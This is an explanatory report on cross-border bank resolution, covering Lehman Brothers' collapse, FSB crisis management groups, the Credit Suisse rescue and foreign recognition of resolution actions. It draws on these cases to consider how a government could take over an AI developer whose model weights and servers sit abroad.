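# Cross-border crisis management and foreign recognition when a state takes over an AI developer

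## State takeover across borders and the failure of Lehman Brothers

In a state takeover, a government takes control of a company by becoming its owner, appointing its managers or directing its decisions. It does this under national law, which it can generally enforce only on its own territory, but large companies rarely operate in only one country. A developer of artificial intelligence (AI) may have its parent company in one country, a research office in a second and data centers in two others. A government that took over the parent would directly control only part of the business. It would depend on foreign courts and governments, which have their own laws and interests, for control of the rest.

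Much of the value of such a takeover would lie in the developer's model weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a trained AI model. The weights are stored as files that anyone with access can copy, and a copy in a foreign data center works as well as the one at headquarters. No state is known to have taken over an AI developer across borders, so any account of how it would go is inference. The most useful experience to draw on comes from banking, where governments have had to deal with failing companies that operated in dozens of countries.

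### Terms from banking

Bank regulators call it resolution when a public authority takes control of a failing bank and restructures or closes it while keeping its vital services running. The home state is the country whose authorities are responsible for the parent company and lead the process. A host state is any other country where the group has a company, an office, equipment or staff.

The treatment of a foreign operation depends largely on its legal form. A subsidiary is a separate company that the parent owns, governed by the law of the place where it is incorporated, while a branch is a local office of the parent with no legal existence of its own. Some countries let the home authority deal with a failed bank's branches on their soil, while others open local proceedings. Both groups of countries put subsidiaries through separate proceedings under local law, according to the *Report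 and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010) from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international committee of bank supervisors. Control of the parent therefore brings control of the subsidiary's shares, but once the subsidiary is insolvent, those shares give little power over the local court or the official it appoints.

A host state can choose to help by recognizing a foreign authority's action, which gives that action legal effect on the host state's territory. Without recognition, or a local measure that produces the same result, an order from the home authority is not legally binding abroad.

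### One business made of many companies

Lehman Brothers was the fourth largest investment bank in the United States, with its headquarters in New York and regional headquarters in London and Tokyo. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision counted 2,985 legal entities in the group, operating in some 50 countries, but the finance professor Richard Herring gives a figure of 7,000 in *The Challenge of Resolving Cross-Border Financial Institutions*. The group's lines of business did not match the boundaries between its legal entities. One Lehman company could perform a trade and another could book it, and the client did not necessarily know.

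Lehman handled cash in the same way. Its companies outside New York did not control their own bank accounts. Money went into and out of accounts at the parent, Lehman Brothers Holdings Inc., which sent each company the cash it needed during the trading day. This description comes from *Witness Statement of Steven Anthony Pearson* (Pearson, 2008), by one of the accountants who took charge in London. The arrangement is efficient while the parent is operating, but if the parent fails after collecting one day's cash and before making the next day's payments, every subsidiary runs out of money at once.

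This happened over the weekend of 13 and 14 September 2008. Lehman's most important company outside the United States was Lehman Brothers International (Europe), here called the London company. It had reported assets of over $450 billion the previous November and had offices in a dozen places from Amsterdam to Seoul. Its directors first met their prospective administrators on Sunday afternoon, while Lehman's managers still expected to find a buyer. In English law, an administrator is an insolvency specialist who runs a failed company on behalf of its creditors. At 11 p.m. the New York headquarters told the London directors that the parent would send no more cash and was preparing to file for bankruptcy. According to Herring, the parent filed at 1:45 a.m. New York time on 15 September, which was 6:45 a.m. in London. An English judge put the London company into administration at 7:56 a.m. Pearson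 and three partners from the accountancy firm PwC had had little more than twelve hours to prepare for a large insolvency, which can take several weeks.

On the Sunday evening, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged to finance Lehman's American brokerage subsidiary so that it could keep trading until Barclays, a British bank, bought most of its business. Nobody financed the London company. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision concluded from this contrast that an orderly wind-down needs a source of cash. Herring judges the episode more harshly, arguing that the United States acted alone to protect its own market and offered no cooperation to the countries that had to deal with the rest of the group.

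No government took Lehman over. The United States had a special resolution regime for banks with insured deposits, but an investment bank fell under general bankruptcy law, and American officials said they lacked the power to do more. Courts and the officials they appointed therefore handled the failure, so it supports only indirect conclusions about a state takeover. An official in charge of one Lehman company had no authority over its sister company in another country, however closely the two had worked together before the failure, and the same limit applies to a state takeover.

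In a 2011 filing with the New York bankruptcy court, Lehman Brothers counted nearly 80 foreign affiliates in insolvency proceedings across sixteen foreign jurisdictions. Everywhere except Japan, liquidators, administrators or similar officials had replaced the old management. The figure of "more than 75", used by the restructuring lawyer Paul Zumbro and others, is an earlier count of separate proceedings rather than affiliates (Zumbro (2010), in *Cross-border Insolvencies and International Protocols*). Zumbro describes a general pattern in which a corporate group with closely integrated finances and operations becomes a set of disconnected legal entities once insolvency begins.

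### What the London administrators could not reach

Pearson signed the witness statement on 6 October 2008, three weeks into the administration. It was meant to win the High Court's approval for an orderly way of handling clients' claims, so Pearson had a reason to stress the difficulties. But later accounts support its main points, and few other sources are as detailed.

The administrators began with no cash. In the first two days they negotiated a loan from an investment firm, Carval Investors, to make sure they could pay the staff for September. Opening accounts at the big commercial banks was risky, because a bank with a claim against Lehman might have kept any deposit to cover it. The Bank of England opened accounts for them instead, and within three weeks more than sixty were open or in preparation. Money that had already left the country was harder to recover. The administrators were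 writing to the American companies about apparent transfers of some $8.2 billion from before the collapse. Another $1 billion of client money was on deposit at Lehman's German bank, which the German regulator had put under a moratorium on 15 September. German law allowed the regulator to protect the bank's position in this way, but the moratorium left the London company unable to get at the money.

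Nobody had updated the London company's books reliably since 11 September, and the administrators believed that over 140,000 trades had failed. Information on hedge fund clients' positions was spread across eight systems, and contracts had no central archive. Significant parts of the technology ran from the United States and India.

The American side of Lehman then sold Barclays much of what the London administrators needed. The New York court heard the proposed sale on 19 September, four days after the collapse. The administrators' lawyers raised concerns at the hearing, particularly about computer systems and intellectual property, but the court approved the sale. Herring reports that Lehman had been running over 2,600 software applications, poorly documented and dependent on one another, and that most of the systems for trading, valuation and accounting went to Barclays. Barclays then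 loaded its own confidential data into some of them, which made it harder to give others access. Many Lehman companies abroad had enormous difficulty working out their balance sheets. Barclays eventually agreed to give access to some of the essential information.

This loss is probably the part of the Lehman record with the closest parallel in an AI company. The London company still legally existed and had its building and many of its people, but it could not work properly because it depended on machines and software controlled by somebody who owed it nothing. A foreign research office that reaches its models through servers in another country would be similarly exposed.

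The administrators also had difficulty with staffing. About 5,300 people worked for the British companies in administration or in connection with their business. Most of those at the London company were on loan from a separate Lehman service company, and that arrangement continued because the same administrators took over both companies. But some expatriates had contracts with the American brokerage, which was insolvent and controlled by an American trustee. Competitors were making offers to key people, and only a few employees could operate the document systems that the administrators needed to search.

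The administrators decided to keep as many useful people as they could. Nearly a year later, about 400 Lehman veterans still worked at the London headquarters, according to a newspaper interview with Tony Lomas, another of the four administrators (Leftly, *Untangling Lehman's assets*). Lomas called the decision to keep the infrastructure a "masterstroke", but he thought the quick sale to Barclays had cut the American officials off from the information they needed to work out who owed what to whom.

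Clients suffered most visibly. About 100 banks, clearing houses and other institutions around the world held securities for the London company and its clients. Most had withdrawn the administrators' online access, and some would not release assets or disclose what they held. Several hedge funds told the administrators that the freeze might put them out of business. According to Leftly, the London company held $29.8 billion for clients when it collapsed, and almost a year later it had returned $13.1 billion. Of the remainder, $6.9 billion was with Lehman affiliates in the United States and Japan.

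Borders were only one cause of that delay, and a failed investment bank with a single office would have had some of the same problems. The ownership of about $9 billion more was unclear because records were bad and contracts had let Lehman use clients' securities as its own. English law also added to the delay. In 2009 the High Court ruled that it had no jurisdiction to approve a scheme that had taken eight months to prepare and would have set a deadline for clients' claims.

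### The protocol and the officials who stayed out

The officials in charge of the various Lehman companies could see the drawbacks of working separately. When the media group Maxwell Communication failed in 1991, insolvency officials in England and the United States had agreed on a protocol, a written framework for coordinating the two sets of proceedings, and carried out a joint plan without a serious clash between the courts. Lehman's American managers wanted the same for their group. This was a much bigger undertaking, since by Zumbro's account nobody had tried to coordinate more than three jurisdictions in this way before.

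On 12 May 2009 the American side of the Lehman bankruptcy signed the Cross-Border Insolvency Protocol for the Lehman Brothers Group of Companies with officials from Hong Kong, Singapore, Australia and Germany. Officials from the Netherlands, the Netherlands Antilles, Switzerland and Luxembourg joined later, as did the trustee of the American brokerage. The signatories agreed to share information, preserve assets, coordinate claims and let their courts communicate directly. They also set up a special procedure for debts that Lehman companies owed one another. The American side presented the protocol as a partial remedy for the lack of "an international governing body with uniform oversight" (City AM, *PwC in fight with US firms over Lehman*).

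The protocol was not binding. It describes itself as "a statement of intentions and guidelines", a phrase that the law firm Morgan Lewis highlighted in *Caught in the Corporate Web* (2009). Lehman's lawyer told the New York judge, James Peck, that conclusions reached under the protocol might still need the court's approval, according to The Royal Gazette's *Lehman strikes protocol agreement for dealing with foreign entities*. The lawyer also reported that the administrators of the London company did not intend to take part. Peck approved the protocol and said that he would like to see the administrators at the first meeting, in London. Japan and Bermuda had not signed either, and are not among the signatories in the 2011 filing.

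Lomas explained the London administrators' refusal in the interview with Leftly. They were willing to cooperate with others but reluctant to join "a global agreement that might not be beneficial to our creditors". Lomas thought that even signing a non-binding agreement would create "moral obligations" that could interfere with the administrators' independence and their duty to the London company's creditors and clients.

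The London administrators had reasons not to cooperate with the American companies, although Herring concludes that the lack of cooperation destroyed significant value. They were pursuing those companies for billions of dollars. The law also required them to look after the creditors of one company, and any concession for the good of the group might have reduced what those creditors recovered. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision treated this as a structural problem, noting that cooperation among insolvency officials may conflict with their duties to the creditors of each entity.

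Some creditors thought the protocol did little for them. Morgan Lewis gave the example of a firm that owes $1 million to one Lehman company and is owed $1 million by another. Although it would make sense to cancel the two debts, the Lehman companies were separate, so the firm had to pay its debt in full at once and then wait years for a fraction of what it was owed. The protocol did not change that rule.

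The London officials continued to cooperate after refusing to sign the protocol. The group had last closed its accounts on 31 August 2008, two weeks before the collapse, so there was no agreed record of what its companies owed one another on the day they failed. Staff from the London company, the American parent, Barclays and the Japanese bank Nomura, which had bought Lehman's European and Asian investment banking operations, together produced a full set of accounts as of 14 September. The signatories then used those accounts as the starting point for settling debts within the group. In December 2009 the London and Japanese officials, neither of whom had joined the protocol, exchanged client assets worth about $1 billion in each direction (PwC, *Client Asset Update*, 2009). Holding assets that the other side wanted seems to have mattered more than signing the protocol.

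Even so, progress was slow. By its 2011 filing, Lehman Brothers had reached final settlements with only one foreign affiliate, the German bank.

### Payment in full after 17 years

The London company's administrators took in £27.8 billion and paid every creditor in full with statutory interest, according to Octus' *Lehman Brothers Europe Closes 17-Year Chapter as Court Ends Historic Administration* (2025). The High Court ended the administration on 8 October 2025. The company was solvent, which is rare at that stage, and its shareholder undertook to put it into a liquidation that English law reserves for solvent companies (Restructuring GlobalView, 2025).

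The company had to borrow to pay a month's wages in September 2008, but it was eventually able to cover all its debts. It had lacked access to its assets, and regaining that access took years. This was harder to see at the time, when markets were falling and nobody could value the assets with confidence. Not every company in the group had enough assets to cover its debts. In 2011 Lehman Brothers expected ordinary unsecured creditors of one American subsidiary, its foreign exchange dealer, to recover 35.8 percent of their claims.

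The delay also did harm, because interest paid years later does not help a hedge fund that has closed in the meantime. Herring cites an estimate by the American bankruptcy's administrators that at least $75 billion was wasted because Lehman had not prepared for bankruptcy at all. The estimate is rough and comes from people with a stake in how the failure is explained, but the London administrators had twelve hours' notice, which also suggests that Lehman was unprepared.

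Time would probably matter even more to a government taking over an AI developer. Creditors can accept late payment with interest, but a government that wanted to shut down a dangerous model or prevent the theft of its weights would need control of the foreign servers within hours or days. A court ruling in its favor several years later would be of little use. This is an inference from one bank's failure, and an AI company might be simpler to untangle than Lehman was.

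During the crisis, the Group of Twenty major economies set up the Financial Stability Board and charged it with improving how countries resolve international banks. In 2011 the board adopted an international standard, the *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions*. It calls on governments to plan for each large bank's failure in standing groups of home and host authorities, and to have legal means of giving effect to one another's actions.

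## Crisis management groups for global banks

The officials in charge of Lehman's companies tried to organize their cooperation after the collapse, when each already owed a duty to one company's creditors. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) wanted governments to arrange this in advance. The wording of its twelve Key Attributes has not changed since 2011, but the current edition, *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024), includes long annexes of guidance. Key Attribute 8 calls for a crisis management group for each financial firm whose failure could disrupt the global financial system, and Key Attribute 9 calls for a cooperation agreement between the authorities involved. At the end of 2024, regulators counted 29 banks whose failure could do this, here called global banks.

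### Who joins and what they promise

Under Key Attribute 8, a crisis management group should include the bank supervisors, resolution authorities, central banks, finance ministries and deposit insurers of the home state and key host states. The FSB's *Good Practices for Crisis Management Groups* (2021) reports that actual groups generally include supervisors and resolution authorities, but only some include central banks, deposit insurers or finance ministries.

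A host state belongs in the crisis management group if the bank has a company or branch there that is "material" to the resolution of the bank as a whole. How much the country depends on the bank is not part of the test. If a global bank has 1 percent of its assets in a small country, but its subsidiary there holds a third of all deposits, the subsidiary's failure would be a national emergency. The home authority could still restructure the bank without the subsidiary, so the country would probably not be a member. Under Key Attribute 8, members are expected only to "cooperate closely" with such countries. Home authorities also set the criteria for membership and run the approval process.

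Each cooperation agreement covers one bank. It names the authorities that sign it and the parts of the bank it covers, and it sets out what each authority does before and during a crisis. The authorities have to describe how they will exchange information and which national laws allow this. They also agree on how to prepare a plan for the bank's failure, how to judge whether the plan would work, and how particular measures would take effect across borders. They should make the agreement's existence public, but they can keep its terms confidential.

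Most importantly, the home authority undertakes to inform and consult the host authorities in good time when the bank's condition worsens and before taking any significant step, and host authorities undertake to do the same before using their own powers. The FSB's guidance adds that a home authority should give warning early enough "to allow practical cooperation", whereas Lehman's directors in London had only one night's notice.

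These are duties to consult, so no authority needs another's consent. A crisis management group has no powers of its own, so it cannot order a member to release assets or follow the plan. National authorities hold the power to replace a bank's directors or transfer its business, and they act under national law. The FSB's decisions are not legally binding, and each cooperation agreement must state whether and how far it is binding. Under the guidance, host authorities should promise not to pre-empt the home authority, but they may reserve the right to act alone if the home authority fails to act effectively and their own financial stability is at risk. The guidance does not name an arbiter to decide whether those conditions are met.

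A signed cooperation agreement may matter less than the habit of working together. Most crisis management groups had one by 2021, but the FSB found that groups without one could still meet and exchange information.

### One year of a group's work

Groups organize their work differently, but the standard and the good practices describe a common yearly cycle. The home authority prepares the agenda, usually with suggestions from the hosts, and chairs the meetings.

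Much of the work concerns the resolution plan, which the home authority writes and the group reviews. The plan identifies the services that must continue, such as payments, and ways to preserve them or close them down in an orderly way. It also lists the data officials would need, the obstacles they expect and the ways to end public control. Plans for global banks generally rely on bail-in, in which the authority cancels the shareholders' stakes and turns some of the bank's debt into new shares, so that investors bear the losses and the bank has fresh capital. Many plans apply the bail-in only to the parent company, under the home authority's powers, so that foreign subsidiaries can stay open. Host authorities in the group should see the parts of the plan that affect their countries, and they may keep their own plans for local operations. The standard calls for an annual review, but the FSB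 noted in 2021 that some mature plans might need one less often.

The group then considers whether the plan would work, in what regulators call a resolvability assessment. The home authority conducts it, taking account of the hosts' assessments of local subsidiaries. The FSB's guidance sets out three stages:

1. The authorities identify which strategies are feasible, meaning that they have the legal powers and the practical capacity to carry them out at short notice. They ask, for example, whether a subsidiary could keep its computer services if the company supplying them failed.
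2. They judge whether each feasible strategy is credible, meaning that using it would not itself do unacceptable damage to the financial system or the economy.
3. They decide what the bank or the authorities must change, and by when. Authorities should have the power to make a bank simplify its structure if necessary.

The second stage depends mostly on judgment. The guidance describes the criteria for measuring the wider effects of a failure as "at a nascent stage".

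Home authorities also report to the FSB on each bank every two years, using a common questionnaire. The latest round covered all 29 global banks, and the groups said they were broadly satisfied with their progress, according to the FSB's *2025 Resolution Report* (2026). Some banks could report their cash position in less than two days. The authorities were less satisfied with preparations for carrying out a bail-in across borders, keeping services running and winding down trading portfolios. Because home authorities assess banks they oversee themselves, the results are better evidence of remaining gaps than of how a bank would fare in a crisis.

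Every group meets at least once a year, often in person for a full day. Members receive the papers in advance, and some groups hold a preparatory call. Senior decision-makers and technical specialists attend, and some groups arrange a separate session for the most senior officials. The bank's managers usually present their progress and may demonstrate the software that maps which company provides which service. Some groups then ask the managers to leave so that the authorities can compare views before questioning them. Afterwards the home authority may send the bank a letter setting out the group's priorities for the coming year.

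The members also commit to periodic exercises in which officials work through an imagined failure. These exercises were the least developed part of the cycle in 2021. Several groups were writing step-by-step playbooks for what each authority would do in a crisis, but most had not tested them. Workshops on single topics were more common. In 2019 the Swiss regulator held one on whether a bank in trouble could move spare cash between companies and countries, the problem that had left Lehman's London company without money. By 2025 many countries had run scenario tests on cash, valuation or crisis communication, and some had held joint exercises across borders.

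The 2021 good practices came from a survey in the second half of 2020. Authorities from twelve jurisdictions (counting the euro area's banking union as one) replied. All considered the groups effective, but they asked for more frequent and deeper exchanges of information and for more testing. These authorities run or attend the groups themselves, and none had yet used one to resolve a global bank.

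### Confidential information

A crisis management group cannot plan without information that would be dangerous to release. News that officials are preparing for a bank's failure could start a run on the bank, and the files may contain details about customers and trading partners. An authority therefore needs what the FSB calls a legal gateway, a provision in national law that lets it disclose such information to a foreign authority for resolution purposes.

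The recipient must agree to use the information only for resolution work and to show it only to staff who need it for that work. It may not pass the information on, even to another member of the group, without the supplying authority's consent. If a court or parliament demands the documents, the recipient should warn the supplying authority, where the law allows, and take reasonable steps to resist disclosure. The guidance also asks countries to exempt foreign authorities' information from their freedom of information laws. For the most sensitive material, the parties may limit sharing to top officials.

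National law can still block information sharing. Bank secrecy and data protection rules may forbid the transfer of customer data. Some laws allow sharing only if the other country allows comparable sharing in return, and an authority may refuse to share if it thinks the recipient's confidentiality rules are too weak. A member that cannot disclose an important part of a plan should explain why and look for a way around the restriction, but the cooperation agreement cannot override national law.

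An authority that has never dealt with the home authority may need to negotiate a confidentiality agreement before it can receive anything, and there may be no time for that in a crisis. Members of established groups can use secure mail or shared document platforms, such as the Swiss regulator's Trust Room.

### Credit Suisse

The main live test of these arrangements was the Credit Suisse crisis of March 2023, when the bank was the second largest in Switzerland. It was also the first serious test of the framework that governments built after 2008, according to *The failure of a global systemically important bank* (2024), an article in a German banking law journal. The bank's home authority, the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA), concluded that clients and investors had lost confidence because of repeated scandals, management errors and a poorly executed strategy (FINMA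 2023). The FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) gives the fullest description of the work of the bank's crisis management group.

FINMA began intensive crisis management of Credit Suisse in the summer of 2022 and called more frequent meetings of the crisis management group. In the first half of October, clients and trading partners withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day. The bank survived because it had about 230 billion francs in cash and assets it could sell quickly. FINMA then began planning in detail for the bank's failure. It kept the group's members informed about the bank's condition, the possible outcomes and the strategy it would use, and went through the draft resolution order with them.

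After years of preparation, the group still lacked two American authorities that it needed, even though the United States was important to Credit Suisse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would have a say in any deal involving American investors, and its rules could affect the bail-in. New York State's financial regulator had jurisdiction over the bank's New York branch. FINMA invited both in November 2022. The SEC took some time to join because its commissioners had to approve the terms of the existing cooperation agreements.

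By March the authorities had a complete plan. FINMA would apply a bail-in to the parent company, cancelling its existing shares and converting the bank's bail-in bonds into new shares. New managers would take over, and the Swiss National Bank would provide up to 100 billion francs in cash with a government guarantee. FINMA had valued the bank for the plan in November and again in March. The second valuation suggested that Credit Suisse would reopen with top-quality capital equal to about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets, far more than a large bank normally holds.

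Host authorities had worked on the details. Some of the bonds were under English law, so British officials needed to prepare to recognise the Swiss order. FINMA was writing the order in German and gave foreign colleagues English translations of its drafts. The members agreed on the steps and the timetable, although American securities law remained a legal difficulty. FINMA at first needed seven to ten days' notice to carry out the plan and eventually reduced this to five. A government that took over an AI developer without a crisis management group would have to begin this work on the day of the takeover.

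The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in the United States had put other banks under stress, and doubts about Credit Suisse grew after it delayed publishing its annual accounts and a large shareholder made a widely reported statement. A second wave of withdrawals began on Wednesday, 15 March. The bank asked the Swiss National Bank for 50 billion francs, and that evening the central bank and FINMA announced that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. On Saturday morning FINMA sent members of the crisis management group near-final documents for the resolution. It had also told them that a merger was possible, and before the weekend ended it contacted supervisors in Asia and the Pacific, where markets would open first.

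On Sunday, 19 March, the Swiss authorities chose the merger. UBS, the largest Swiss bank, agreed to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs in UBS shares. The government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets after UBS had borne the first 5 billion, and the central bank offered two new credit facilities of up to 100 billion francs each. An emergency decree prevented both banks' shareholders from voting on the deal. FINMA also ordered Credit Suisse to cancel about 16 billion francs of a risky type of bond, whose terms allowed this if the state gave support. These bondholders lost everything while Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares, although in a resolution shareholders lose their money first.

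#### Why the authorities set the plan aside

The Swiss authorities had rejected nationalization early, which left the merger and the bail-in. They thought the merger was more likely to calm the markets, because clients and creditors would know immediately who was backing the bank. The bail-in would have converted more than 50 billion francs of investors' claims into shares just after several American banks had failed, and the authorities feared the effects in Switzerland and abroad. They also doubted that clients would trust Credit Suisse on its own, even with plenty of capital. FINMA regarded resolution as a last resort, but said it would have gone ahead with it that Sunday if the two banks had not reached an agreement.

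In terms of the resolvability assessment, the plan was feasible, but the authorities did not find it credible enough. FINMA had given Credit Suisse full marks for its resolution planning only months before the rescue, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023). Those marks reflected the bank's preparation and could not establish how markets would react on a given day.

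Other observers thought the danger was smaller. Thirteen large investors told the FSB that the market had generally expected a resolution, with losses for bondholders, and had regarded Credit Suisse's problems as specific to that bank. The Expert Group on Banking Stability, an eight-member Swiss panel, interviewed foreign officials and private institutions, most of whom considered a global financial crisis much less likely than the Swiss central bank and finance ministry did. Nobody can check who was right, because the bail-in never took place.

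#### What the reviews concluded

The FSB concluded that its framework was sound because it had given the Swiss authorities a workable alternative to the merger. Host authorities confirmed that they had been ready to support the resolution. The review also called for better sources of emergency cash, more exercises, wider contact with foreign authorities and more than one prepared option for each bank. For example, nobody had planned to sell the whole of Credit Suisse through a resolution, because the bank seemed too large and complex.

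The board was judging its own standard, in consultation with the authorities that had handled the case, so its factual account deserves more confidence than its favorable verdict. The host authorities' readiness to support a foreign order is an encouraging sign for the groups, but keeping that promise is harder once local investors are losing money. A group also cannot hold the home state to the plan. The Swiss government spent months preparing one course of action with its partners and then took another, as it was entitled to do.

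Swiss reviewers were more critical of the national rules. The Expert Group on Banking Stability wrote that the rescue had raised questions about whether the Swiss regime for very large banks was viable. It wanted changes to crisis management, emergency cash, supervision and capital rules, and pointed out that the same solution would not be available again, according to finews.asia's *Financial Market Experts Want Finma to Have More Power*. If UBS failed, there would be no other large Swiss bank to buy it. FINMA's chief executive, Urban Angehrn, nevertheless argued that the preparations had given the authorities options that "simply did not exist ten years ago", Swissinfo reported.

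In June 2025 the Swiss government set out reforms that would require more capital from large banks with foreign subsidiaries, give FINMA stronger powers and prepare a wider choice of resolution measures. The FSB reported that the government planned to publish most of the draft legislation for consultation in the summer of 2026. The state's direct financial risk had ended in August 2023, when UBS gave up the loss guarantee. Credit Suisse had repaid the government-backed loans by the end of that May.

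### Countries without a seat

The FSB found that Switzerland should have reached out more widely. A global bank's failure may do more damage in a country outside the crisis management group than in the countries where the bank mainly operates. Even indirect effects can require a quick response. When Credit Suisse's risky bonds became worthless, authorities including the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the Bank of England issued statements to reassure holders of similar bonds from other banks.

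Smaller host countries had complained for years about their exclusion from crisis management groups. The FSB (2014) explained that it generally limited membership to keep the groups efficient and their decisions effective, and it proposed guidance on sharing information with countries outside them. New Rules for Global Finance, a campaigning coalition, replied that these countries were likely to be developing economies with little leverage over a global bank, and that losses there might count as "collateral damage". Its *Comments on FSB Consultative Document* (2014) asked for a seat for any country where the bank was important to the local financial system. It also warned that a host left without information might have to protect itself by acting alone, which could disrupt the resolution of the whole bank.

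The consultation drew eleven responses, and most respondents broadly agreed with the proposed process, according to the FSB's *Overview of responses to the public consultation* (2015). Respondents disagreed about who should decide whether a bank was important to a host country. The British Bankers' Association wanted to give more weight to the view of the bank and its existing crisis management group, because it expected host authorities to exaggerate the bank's local importance and a "plethora" of them to demand information. According to De Oliveira's *Brief Analysis of FSB Guidance on Strengthening Cooperation and Information Sharing* (2015), Poland's financial supervisor and New Rules for Global Finance preferred the host's judgment.

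The final guidance, published in November 2015, gave the excluded countries part of what they wanted. A host authority can send the home authority an assessment of the bank's local importance, based on factors such as its size there and how easily other banks could replace its services. If the two disagree, the home authority should normally accept the host's view if it meets the criteria. The host then becomes eligible for information through a larger group, a regional group or a bilateral arrangement. It does not gain a seat in the crisis management group, because the FSB sees membership as a balance between efficiency and inclusiveness. The home authority can also withhold information if the host's confidentiality rules fall short. De Oliveira thinks this condition could shut out the countries least able to meet it.

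By 2021 the home authorities of at least five global banks had arrangements with countries outside the crisis management group. The FSB surveyed its members again after the 2023 bank failures, and its 2025 Resolution Report records that few host authorities had used the assessment of local importance. Home authorities had mostly welcomed the assessments that hosts shared, and channels that existed before a crisis had worked better during it. Respondents suggested that home authorities also consider factors such as time zones, the local role of branches and the effect of a bail-in on local markets.

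The survey also found that some groups had admitted outside authorities as observers, which helped to spread information but may make members speak less frankly. In January 2026 the FSB reissued its good practices with a supplementary note on communicating with host authorities outside the groups. It planned no major changes to its resolution standards that year because it had concluded that the remaining gaps were in execution. A country outside a bank's group therefore still has to ask the home authority for information, preferably well before the bank is in trouble.

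## How host states give effect to a foreign bank takeover

A crisis management group can agree on a plan, but the home authority's order still needs legal force in each country where the bank has property, contracts or investors. Credit Suisse's bonds under English law were an example. Key Attribute 7 describes the laws a host state needs to act quickly on such an order.

### Key Attribute 7

Under the FSB's standard, a country's law should not trigger automatic action when a foreign authority intervenes in a bank. If a host's law closed the local branch as soon as the home authority took over the parent, the bank would start to break up before anyone had decided that it should. The host keeps the right to take its own measures where its financial stability requires them and effective international cooperation is missing, but it should consider the damage they might do in other countries.

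The host's resolution authority should have powers over the local branches of foreign banks that it can use to support the home authority. For example, it might order local property to be transferred to a bridge institution, a temporary company that takes over a failed bank's vital business. It should act alone only in exceptional cases and after consulting the home authority, as the cooperation agreements provide.

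Key Attribute 7.5 calls for "transparent and expedited processes" to give effect to foreign resolution measures, so that the home authority can quickly gain control of a branch, the shares in a subsidiary or other local assets. The standard sets no deadline in hours or days.

The host helps only if the foreign resolution treats creditors equitably. Local creditors could otherwise have claimed the assets that the host releases, so the host has reason to check that these creditors will rank equally with those in the home state. National laws should not discriminate between creditors by nationality or by where the bank owes the money. Creditors should also have a right to compensation if they receive less than they would have in a liquidation.

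The standard makes it harder to undo a resolution. If a resolution authority acted lawfully and in good faith, courts should award compensation instead of reversing its measures. The authority's staff should have protection from liability, including when they act in support of a foreign resolution. Without that protection, an official might hesitate to release billions in local assets at short notice.

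### Recognition, supportive measures and contract clauses

The FSB's *Principles for Cross-border Effectiveness of Resolution Actions* (2015) offer guidance on putting this into national law. They cover banks that have a branch or subsidiary abroad, as well as banks that only hold assets there or have contracts under foreign law. According to *Cross-Border Recognition of Resolution Actions* (Eitel, Gladin and colleagues, 2014), the draft that the board consulted on in September 2014 set out seven elements for national statutes.

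Suppose a home authority moves a failed bank's business to a bridge institution. The bank has a branch abroad that holds government bonds through a local custodian, and it has derivatives contracts with local firms.

If the host state has a recognition statute, the home authority notifies the host of the transfer. A resolution authority or court in the host state then checks whether the statute gives grounds to refuse recognition. Once that body recognizes the transfer, the custodian must treat the bridge institution as the owner of the bonds. Officials who have read the drafts in advance might decide within hours. A host that has not prepared, or that needs a court hearing, will probably take longer.

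The host can reach the same result through a supportive measure, in which its resolution authority makes a separate order under host law requiring the custodian to transfer the bonds. The authority must meet that law's conditions for using this power, and in practice those conditions are the grounds for refusal. If the law allows a transfer only when the local branch is failing, for example, the authority may be unable to help while the branch is sound. The authority also has to write an order that matches the foreign one, which takes time.

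Two trade bodies, the Institute of International Finance (IIF) and the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), preferred recognition. Their paper *Cross border Recognition of Resolution* accepts that either method can work but argues that recognition is more likely to produce fair and consistent results across a bank. They wanted the home state's law to determine how far the resolution reached, because countries had given their authorities different powers. Banks have an interest in uniform treatment, but the concern is reasonable because, with separate measures in ten countries, two firms holding the same kind of contract with the same bank could be treated differently.

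With contract clauses, the host state does not have to make a decision during the crisis. The bank's counterparties agree in advance to accept the effects of a foreign resolution, and a court can enforce that agreement like any other contract term. The FSB's *Overview of Responses to the Public Consultation to Principles for Cross-border Effectiveness* (2015) describes the two main uses of these clauses.

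One use of recognition is to stop counterparties from cancelling financial contracts. A derivatives contract often lets one side cancel and demand settlement when the other enters insolvency or resolution. If thousands of counterparties did this at once, the bank could within a day lose its cash and its protection against market movements. The Key Attributes therefore let an authority suspend cancellation rights briefly, for example for up to two business days. The suspension covers only rights that arise from the resolution, so a counterparty can still cancel if the bank stops paying. But a suspension under the home state's law might not bind a counterparty whose contract is governed by another country's law.

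In October 2014 the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, an industry body, announced a protocol in which parties to derivatives contracts accept these suspensions across borders. The trade publication Finance Magnates reported that the 18 largest dealers were to adopt it that November. Contractual or statutory suspensions would then cover over 90 percent of the trading those dealers did directly with their counterparties.

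The other use is in bonds, where the buyer agrees in advance to a bail-in by the home authority, even if foreign law governs the bond.

A clause takes effect without the host authority's approval, but it binds only the parties that agreed to it. It cannot replace a branch's managers or make the custodian in the example hand over the government bonds. The FSB considered clauses critical until countries had passed recognition statutes, and thought they could complement those statutes afterward.

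### The European Union

*Directive 2014/59/EU* (2014), the EU's bank resolution directive, has separate rules for resolutions that begin outside the EU. The EU can negotiate agreements with other countries on cooperation between resolution authorities, and if an agreement covers recognition, its terms take priority. Guo (2020), in *Recognition of foreign bank resolution actions*, found no such agreement and doubted that future ones would cover recognition, because the directive focuses on sharing information. A 2017 arrangement between the EU's Single Resolution Board and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the American agency that resolves banks, is not binding and leaves recognition to each side.

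Without an agreement, Article 94 applies. If the foreign bank has subsidiaries or significant branches in at least two member states, their authorities meet in a European resolution college and try to reach a joint decision. If they fail, each national authority decides for itself but must consider the effects on the other member states. One member state could therefore recognize a resolution that another refuses to recognize. The Single Resolution Board can resolve large euro-area banks directly, but it can only make a recommendation about a foreign resolution. A national authority that does not follow the recommendation must explain why.

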